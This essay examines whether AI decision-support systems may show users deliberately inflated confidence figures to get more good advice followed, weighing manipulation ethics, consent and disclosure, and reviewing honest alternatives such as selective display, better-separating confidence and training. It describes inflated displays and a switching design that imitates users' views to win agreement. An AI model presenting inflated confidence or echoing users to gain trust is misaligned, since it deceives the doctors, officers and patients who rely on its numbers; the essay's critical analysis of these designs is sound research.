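Showing users inflated confidence may be wrong even when it is meant to help them. According to the encyclopedia, few if any philosophers defend the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms the person. Many think it always or usually counts against an action, though a large enough benefit can outweigh it. If so, designers should prefer any honest method that works as well, and they usually have time to look for one. The 2022 trials compared inflated numbers with plain ones but did not test an honest display designed to increase people's use of good advice.

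The benefit is also an average. On the sarcasm task, by a rough estimate, 43 of every 100 extra switches to the AI's answer would replace a right answer with a wrong one. In a hospital, those 43 would be patients whose doctor gave up a correct diagnosis because of a number that the designers knew was too high. Doctors would also make mistakes if shown the model's own estimate, but they would be acting on the best available information.

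### "Every display shapes choices"

Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that showing users inflated confidence works like a nudge, a small change in how a choice is presented that steers people without forcing them. They say that people are poor at intuitive probability, so a user who sees 0.7 may not fully absorb what it means, and a modified number could help.

Defenders of nudges argue that a neutral presentation often doesn't exist. A surgeon can describe an operation by its 90% survival rate or its 10% death rate, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when they hear the survival rate. Even a surgeon who gives both has to say one first. Software designers likewise have to choose a font, a colour, a position and a number of decimal places. Since some influence is inevitable, they argue, designers may as well choose the presentation that helps users.

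The encyclopedia answers with the example of Jones, who can't avoid bumping into other passengers on a crowded subway car. He deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late for his interview. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse doing it deliberately. Similarly, the fact that people are always subject to accidental influences doesn't make it acceptable to influence them on purpose by non-rational means.

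The surgeon's example also does not apply to the 92%. Both of her descriptions are true, and a patient who hears one can work out the other by subtraction. A doctor shown 92% cannot work out the 80% estimate from what is on her screen. If the nudge works on a user who sees 86% when the estimate is 70%, she comes away with 86%. The unavoidable choice is between true presentations, such as "80% likely to be right" and "wrong one time in five". The nudge reply can justify choosing one of those for its effects, though the encyclopedia warns that even a purely informational nudge may be manipulative in what it selects.

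### Control over the decision

A doctor who takes numbers at face value sets her cut-off by weighing two mistakes against each other. If she treats only above 85%, she considers a needless treatment about 5.7 times as bad as a missed disease, because 0.85 ÷ 0.15 is 5.7. The inflated display multiplies the odds by 2.7, so she now treats patients whose true odds are 2.7 times lower than she meant to require:

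| Her cut-off | How much worse she considers a needless treatment | True estimate at which she now treats | What that cut-off would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 times | 52% | 1.1 times |
| 85% | 5.7 times | 68% | 2.1 times |
| 95% | 19 times | 87% | 7 times |

The display in effect overrides the user's view of how bad each mistake is, and she can't see this. The designers may have thought only about accuracy, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Renzo similarly argues that someone who manipulates a person for her own good adopts her success as his goal but doesn't leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

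Sarah Buss disputes the usual claim that manipulation takes away autonomy. She argues that the manipulated person still makes a choice, and that a rational person would not reject all such influence, since some of it is harmless or even valuable (her main example is courtship). Her argument has some force here, because the doctor can still refuse the recommendation. But the table shows that the doctor has lost control in a narrower sense, because she believes she is following her own policy about risk when she is following a different one.

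For a doctor who reads 92% as 80%, the inflated display instead restores the policy she intended. Like the error in the loan example, the objection about control therefore applies to only some users, and nobody can tell from the screen which ones.

### When a professional relied on the number

Suppose the doctor treats a patient because the displayed confidence of 92% is above her cut-off of 85%, but the recommendation is wrong and the treatment does harm. She acted reasonably on the number she had. Because the designers changed that number to change her decision, they can't fairly claim, as software companies often do, that the professional makes the final decision and so is responsible for it.

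Showing the doctor a lower confidence than the model's estimate could make her decision look worse than it was. If the estimate is 90%, the screen shows 80% and she rejects good advice, a reviewer who finds only the 90% in the records would think she had seen that number and ignored it. A hospital that adjusts its displays would have to record both numbers for each case to judge its staff fairly.

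The false number can also mislead people whom the designers never studied. A doctor who believes it may tell her patient that the software is 92% sure, and the patient may agree to a risky treatment because of it. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation can make consent invalid. The doctor has not deceived or manipulated the patient, but the patient's consent still rests on a number that somebody deliberately distorted.

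Sometimes nobody chooses the distortion. A company might let an algorithm try many displays and keep the one that leads users to accept the most recommendations. The encyclopedia discusses such systems, and one possible view is that an algorithm manipulates when its designers did not take enough care to prevent it. Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate without intending to mislead, by being reckless about their methods. On either view, a company that optimises for acceptance can't excuse an inflated display by saying that nobody intended it.

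How much blame the designers deserve also depends on what users are entitled to expect. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. A computer opponent that bluffs about its cards doesn't violate those terms, since bluffing is part of the game. But doctors use diagnostic software on the understanding that it reports what it finds, so showing them an altered confidence would violate the terms.

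### Would it survive being made public?

Designers should be able to openly defend a practice that affects many people. Showing 92% might meet that standard. A hospital could announce that it raises the software's displayed confidence because doctors tend to underrate the software, and many people would find this reasonable.

Telling doctors about the adjustment may stop it from working. If the hospital publishes the exact rule, a doctor can turn 92% back into 80%, and she will then misread the 80% as 68%, as before. If the notice is vague, she has to guess how much to subtract. In the Singapore experiments, people who learned that an AI was overconfident followed fewer of its answers, both right and wrong. So the adjustment either loses its effect or works only on doctors who ignore the notice. Some would ignore it, just as many people who set their own watch five minutes fast still leave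 the house earlier. But the more an adjustment depends on users not knowing about it, the better it fits the definition of covert influence.

Consent could make the practice honest. A doctor might take a short test of how she reads probabilities, then switch on a setting that adjusts the displayed confidence to match. She could still see the AI's own estimate with one click. If the display showed 92%, the designers would no longer intend her to believe that this was the AI's estimate, and she would know not to repeat it to a patient. By Grotius's definition, an untruth is not a lie if the listener has expressly agreed to hear untruths.

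Grotius also allowed for tacit consent, which he inferred when the deceived person benefits, as when someone comforts a sick friend with a falsehood. This argument is risky for designers to rely on because they can use it to assume the agreement they want. Critics complain that definitions like his excuse too much. A hospital's contract with a vendor also does not amount to consent from its doctors, let alone its patients.

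### Human-aligned confidence

The honesty objection is much weaker against a confidence that the software recomputes using the person's own opinion. When a loan officer likes an applicant and the software raises the displayed chance of repayment from 30% to 60%, the designers believe the 60%, because about 60 of every 100 such applicants repay. The 60% is therefore not a lie. An officer who believes it will have a true belief about the applicant's chances, and she can apply her own cut-off to it.

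A user may still mistake the displayed number for the AI's independent opinion. If it has been adjusted for her own confidence, she will then count her own impression twice. Designers who know this and leave the label as "AI confidence" let her form a false belief, which Chisholm and Feehan would call deception. Participants in the card game who saw corrected confidence had no way of knowing that the number took their own confidence into account.

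A label such as "based on the records and your own rating" would solve this problem. It would also improve the officer's decisions, since her best response is to follow the number without adjusting it. Disclosure makes a recomputed number more useful, whereas it cancels the effect of an inflated one. So users have little reason to object when they learn that a number was recomputed, unless they dislike having the software collect their opinions.

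This defence depends on the numbers being accurate, and adapting them to the user is not enough. The theoretical display that Vodrahalli and colleagues worked out also depends on the person's first answer. The objection applies to it in full, because it shows whatever number will get her to keep or drop that answer, whether or not cases with that number turn out right as often as it implies.

### What developers ask of their own models

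The two best-known sets of rules for chatbots generally weigh against inflating confidence, even to help the user. Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have, says they should convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. It also rules out white lies, so it makes no exception for an overstatement that would help the user. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says they should express uncertainty when it could affect what the user does. It also ranks a confident wrong answer as worse than a hedged wrong answer, and inflating confidence turns hedged wrong answers into confident ones.

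Documents like these can change what models do. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, trained small add-ons for several language models on advice and stories that another model had written based on Claude's constitution. The adapted models resisted attempts to extract harmful answers better than the originals did. This is only weak evidence that rules on confidence would work, because resisting misuse is a different skill from reporting uncertainty accurately.

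The rules apply to what the model writes, but another company may build the screen where people read it. If a model honestly reports 80% confidence and a hospital's software changes it to 92%, the doctor sees a false number even though the model followed its rules.

An honest report can also be inaccurate. A model may sincerely state 95% confidence in answers that are right 80% of the time, and Moore found that current models are overconfident on average. If a hospital corrects the 95% to 80% before showing it to its doctors, it displays a confidence that the model does not hold, but the doctors are better informed.

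## Can people be helped as much by an honest display?

In the 2022 trials, inflated confidence made people a few percentage points more accurate, mostly because they had been neglecting advice that was better than their own judgment. Designers can seek the same gain without displaying a false number. One way is to recompute the displayed confidence from the person's own confidence, though this added only about two points in the card game. Other designs keep the model's estimate and change what is shown around it.

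### Adding a recommendation to the number

Medical software could display 80% with a sentence beside it, such as "at this level, following the software is usually right". The inflated 92% is meant both to inform the doctor and to persuade her. If a separate sentence persuades her instead, the number can stay accurate, and a doctor with her own cut-off can still apply it to the 80%.

A sentence like "following the software is usually right" has to be true in the cases where it could change a decision. Suppose the software gives 200 yes-or-no diagnoses a confidence of 80%, and 160 of them are right. A doctor agrees with 150 of the 200, and 138 of those are right. In the other 50, the software is right 22 times and she is right 28 times. The sentence is true of the 200 cases as a whole, but the advice can only change her decision in the 50 where they disagree, and following it there would make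 her less accurate. A better sentence would be "when doctors disagreed with the software at this level, the software was right 22 times out of 50". To write that, the hospital has to record doctors' opinions before they see the advice, and the average may not fit any particular doctor.

No published experiment seems to have tested a sentence like this. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes the closest one, in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images. Researchers tried a permanent disclaimer about relying on the AI, highlighting of the words the model was unsure of, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally didn't make people better at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. These designs were meant to make people more careful,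 so a sentence that encourages people to follow good advice could work differently.

Giving reasons may work better than encouragement. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%, while the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched. But in a large preregistered experiment, also described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

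### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a system that decides case by case whether to show its estimate. They asked 1,096 online workers to predict how likely criminal defendants were to violate the terms of their pretrial release. American judges also receive computer-generated risk scores on this question. Each worker judged 50 defendants, first giving a prediction between 0% and 100%, which they could revise if the system showed its estimate.

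A separate model decided when to show the estimate, based on the description of the defendant, the estimate and the person's first prediction. Noti and Chen had trained it on 6,250 predictions from an earlier experiment, each labeled with whether the algorithm had been closer to the truth than the person. The score in the table is 1 minus the squared gap between the final prediction and the outcome, so higher is better.

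| When the estimate appeared | Score | Average gap from the outcome | How often people adopted the estimate exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 44 points | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 42 points | 31% |
| At random | 0.755 | 42 points | 68% |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 | 38 points | 74% |
| Only when it really was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 35 points | 72% |

The model showed the estimate in 37% of cases, and people did significantly better this way than when they always saw it. No real system could match the last row, because it uses the outcomes. The gain in score is small. The gain in the average gap is larger but calls for some caution, because people can improve on this measure just by making more extreme predictions. If a defendant's true risk is 30%, for example, a prediction of 30% misses by 42 points on average, while a prediction of 0% misses by only 30.

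The selective display also changed the kind of mistakes people made. Noti and Chen counted predictions above 30% as "high risk". With the selective display, people wrongly classed 23% of defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 38% when the estimate always appeared. But they missed 51% of those who broke their terms, up from 42%. If a third of defendants break their terms, the selective display leads to about ten fewer false alarms and three more misses per 100 defendants. A judge who considers a miss more than about three times as bad as a false alarm would be better off always seeing the estimate.

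People adopted the estimate more than twice as often when it appeared only some of the time. Even in the group that saw it at random, those who saw it less often adopted it more readily (a correlation of −0.23). Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect, and suspect that people get used to advice that is always there. They caution that their design can't isolate what caused the gap between the groups. If scarcity is the cause, designers can get people to respond more strongly by showing the estimate less often, without changing it. The random group still scored lower than the group that always saw the estimate, so a stronger response helps only if the system chooses the right cases in which to show it.

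Showing the estimate less often also preserved people's useful predictions of 0% risk. Without advice, people predicted 0% in about a tenth of cases, and were more accurate than usual when they did. The algorithm never predicted 0%, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped predicting it. Those with the selective display still predicted 0% in 11% of cases.

### Predicting what the advice will do

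Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, use a rule that doesn't require the person's first answer:

value of showing the advice = chance of a mistake without it − chance of a mistake with it

The system shows the advice only if this value is positive. If it can show advice in a limited share of cases, it picks those with the highest values. To estimate the two chances, the designer needs records in which some people judged a case with the advice and others judged the same case without it.

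In recorded decisions about whether emails were fraudulent, people were right about 79% of the time without the AI's answer and 76% with it. The selective rule reached about 81% when it could show the answer for up to 30% of the emails. A simpler rule that showed the answer whenever the AI was unsure never did better than showing no answers. Giacchetta and colleagues explain that uncertainty measures how hard a case is, not how much the advice would help.

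Two live studies with 545 people in total compared letting the rule choose when to show the advice with letting people request it themselves. People classified distorted photographs correctly 80% of the time with the rule and 77% when they chose for themselves. On the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, not a significant difference. One likely reason the rule did no better there is that people matched the advice on 96% of the emails when they had asked for it, but on only 85% when it appeared unrequested. Neither study had a group that always or never saw the advice, so they can't show how much selective display helps overall.

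Holding advice back does not always help. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) notes that always advising is best if people use advice perfectly and weighing it against their own view takes no effort. In that situation, methods that tried to learn when to advise did worse than always advising on three data sets. A rule for when to advise also can't account for information that only the person has, so it may withhold the estimate from a doctor who has missed something, or show it to one who has good reason to disagree.

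### Is it honest to show nothing?

Every number that Noti and Chen's participants saw was the algorithm's own estimate. The algorithm came from an earlier study, and Noti and Chen trained only the model that decides when to show the algorithm's estimates. They kept the two separate partly so that the algorithm could not learn to influence people with biased estimates, as the 2022 curve is designed to do.

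However, choosing when to show a calibrated number can make it inaccurate. Suppose a loan officer's software estimates a 70% chance of repayment for each of 200 applicants, and 140 of them repay. It hides the estimate for 100 applicants whom the officer already handles well, and 80 of those repay. It shows the estimate for the other 100, of whom only 60 repay, so the 70% the officer sees is 10 points too high even though nobody has changed it. The designer can prevent this by recalibrating on the cases where the number appears.

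A blank screen can also mislead. In Noti and Chen's design, it means the system expects the person's own prediction to be at least as accurate as the algorithm's. An officer who knows this can take it as mild reassurance, but one who doesn't might think the software has no estimate. If a doctor misses a disease that the software had rated as likely, she would have good reason to ask why nobody showed her the estimate.

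A vendor could exploit the freedom to choose which estimates to show. If it earns a fee on every loan, it could show only the estimates that favour lending, all of them accurate. Publishing the rule for choosing estimates and adding a button that reveals the hidden ones would deal with most of these objections. But the button might weaken the scarcity effect, and Noti and Chen did not test whether their gain persists when users know the rule. At least the rule would still be usable once people knew it, whereas a doctor who knows the formula for inflating estimates can undo it.

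### A confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

Another approach is to give people a more informative number. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, an opinion article in *PNAS Nexus*, that people often trust an AI more when it displays high confidence, even when it is inaccurate. They argue that measures of metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, will be critical to fixing this.

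Li and Steyvers calculated how much this separation could help. In their theory, a person learns how often the AI is right at each level of displayed confidence, and follows the AI only when that rate is higher than their own chance of being right. The table applies their formula to someone who is right 55% of the time and equally sure of every answer. The last column gives results from their coloured-dots experiment.

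| AI's accuracy | AUC | Accuracy in theory | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

The last row shows how a less accurate AI can be the better adviser. Out of 100 questions, the person follows the AI on about 55, and it is right on 52. She answers the other 45 herself and gets about 25 right, for a total of 77. With an AI that is right 66% of the time but always equally confident, she can't tell which answers to reject, so the best she can do is accept them all and get 66 right.

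These gains are about as large as those from inflated confidence. Raising the AUC from 0.76 to 0.89 added about four points, compared with two to six in the American trial of the inflated display. However, the tasks and people were different, and participants got feedback only in the dots experiment. The theory also assumes that people do as well as usual on the questions the AI gets wrong. If people and the AI tend to get the same hard questions wrong, knowing that the AI is unsure helps less, because the person's own answer is probably wrong too.

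Improving separation is also harder than showing a different number. Li and Steyvers point out that engineers can often fix calibration after training, but better separation typically requires changing the model or its training. A designer could instead choose an existing model that already separates well, perhaps giving up some accuracy. That tradeoff may not come up often, because on a reading-comprehension test of 102 versions of open language models, the more accurate ones generally also had higher AUCs (a correlation of 0.84).

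A less accurate AI is also the wrong choice for people who know very little about the task. Someone who is only guessing should accept every answer, so the most accurate AI is best for them, regardless of how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A hospital might therefore want different models for specialists and for students.

### Teaching people about the AI and themselves

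Designers can also leave the displayed confidence unchanged and help people judge when to use the AI's advice, for example by showing its record. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's stated confidence affected whether people believed its answers were correct, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers. A doctor who rejects too much good advice might respond better to a list of cases where she wrongly overruled the software than to a higher confidence number.

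The list would also teach her about her own judgment. People often ignore advice because they overrate their own judgment, and inflating the AI's confidence doesn't correct that mistake. *Knowing (not) to know* reports two experiments in which experts made predictions for money and could hand any task over to an AI. Those who first received explanations of how the AI reached its predictions became better at judging their own performance, and this led them to hand over more tasks. Zonca and colleagues found that people with better insight into their own accuracy came closer to the ideal use of advice. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that teaching people this insight would improve their use of advice.

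Feedback of this kind can also teach people to copy the AI. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people who saw the selective display made first predictions that matched or beat the algorithm's 62% of the time, compared with 52% for people who never saw an estimate. But their predictions hardly improved when measured against what the defendants did.

The main drawback of training is that it needs known outcomes and plenty of practice, which a loan officer or an occasional chatbot user may not get.

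### Switching between two models

Amin and colleagues propose changing which model gives the advice. They assume people follow an AI less when it contradicts them on cases they feel sure about, so they train one model to imitate people's answers on those cases and another to be right on the cases where people are unsure. For each new case, the system shows the answer of whichever model is more confident.

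In the earlier loan example, the AI disagreed with the officer on 40 of the 100 cases she felt sure about. When she was unsure, she followed its advice 60% of the time and was right 65% of the time. If a model that imitated her handled the cases she felt sure about and disagreed on only five, she would follow the original AI's advice 95% of the time when unsure and be right about 74% of the time, with no change to any displayed confidence.

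Amin and colleagues tested this on pictures of everyday objects and dog breeds, with simulated people who were right 65% of the time on their own:

| Source of the advice | Accuracy of the advice | Accuracy of the simulated people with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Model that imitates people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Model for cases where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the best joint result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
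| Switching between the two specialists | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The switching system helped most, but its advice was right 82.6% of the time, so people would have done even better by accepting all of it. The simulated people could not do that, because the model of their behaviour makes them keep every answer they feel sure of. Real people sometimes give up such answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a study that used visual reasoning puzzles, people adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. An honest disagreement could therefore correct some of their confident mistakes, but that chance is lost if the model imitates them.

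The design is also less honest than it looks. Amin and colleagues' proof that their switching rule works requires the imitating model's confidence to match the chance that it agrees with the person, not the chance that it is right. If the screen showed a doctor that number, 90% would mean that she probably already held this view, but she would take it as independent support for her diagnosis. Leaving the number out would not fix this, because she would still believe that the software had reached the same conclusion on its own.

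An honest version would train both models on the correct answers and use whichever is more reliable for each case. In *Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection*, Trinh, Pham and colleagues propose choosing between models by how well each one's confidence predicts its accuracy. This could improve the advice, but it wouldn't win people's trust by agreeing with them.

### The missing comparison

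None of these experiments showed any group an inflated or understated probability, and the 2022 trials tested none of these designs. The gains come from different tasks, people and AIs, so we can't tell from them whether an honest display helps as much as an adjusted one.

A direct test would give everyone the same task and the same AI, and record each person's answer before any advice appeared. One group would see the AI's calibrated confidence and another an inflated version. Three more groups would see the calibrated confidence, one with a record of past disagreements beside it, one only when it was likely to help, and one after a training session on their own and the AI's past results. Researchers should run the test once with an AI that is clearly better than the participants and once with one that is about as good, because inflation is most likely to do harm in the second case.

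The groups would have to be much larger than in 2022, when about 25 people saw each display on each task. In the coloured-dots experiment, people's final accuracy typically differed from their group's average by about 8 points, so a study would need about 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference. Five groups would take 1,250 people, only slightly more than Noti and Chen recruited.

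Besides measuring accuracy, the researchers should ask participants how likely they think each piece of advice is to be right. This would show whether a display helps people by informing them or by misleading them. The researchers should then tell each group exactly how its display worked and give everyone another set of questions.
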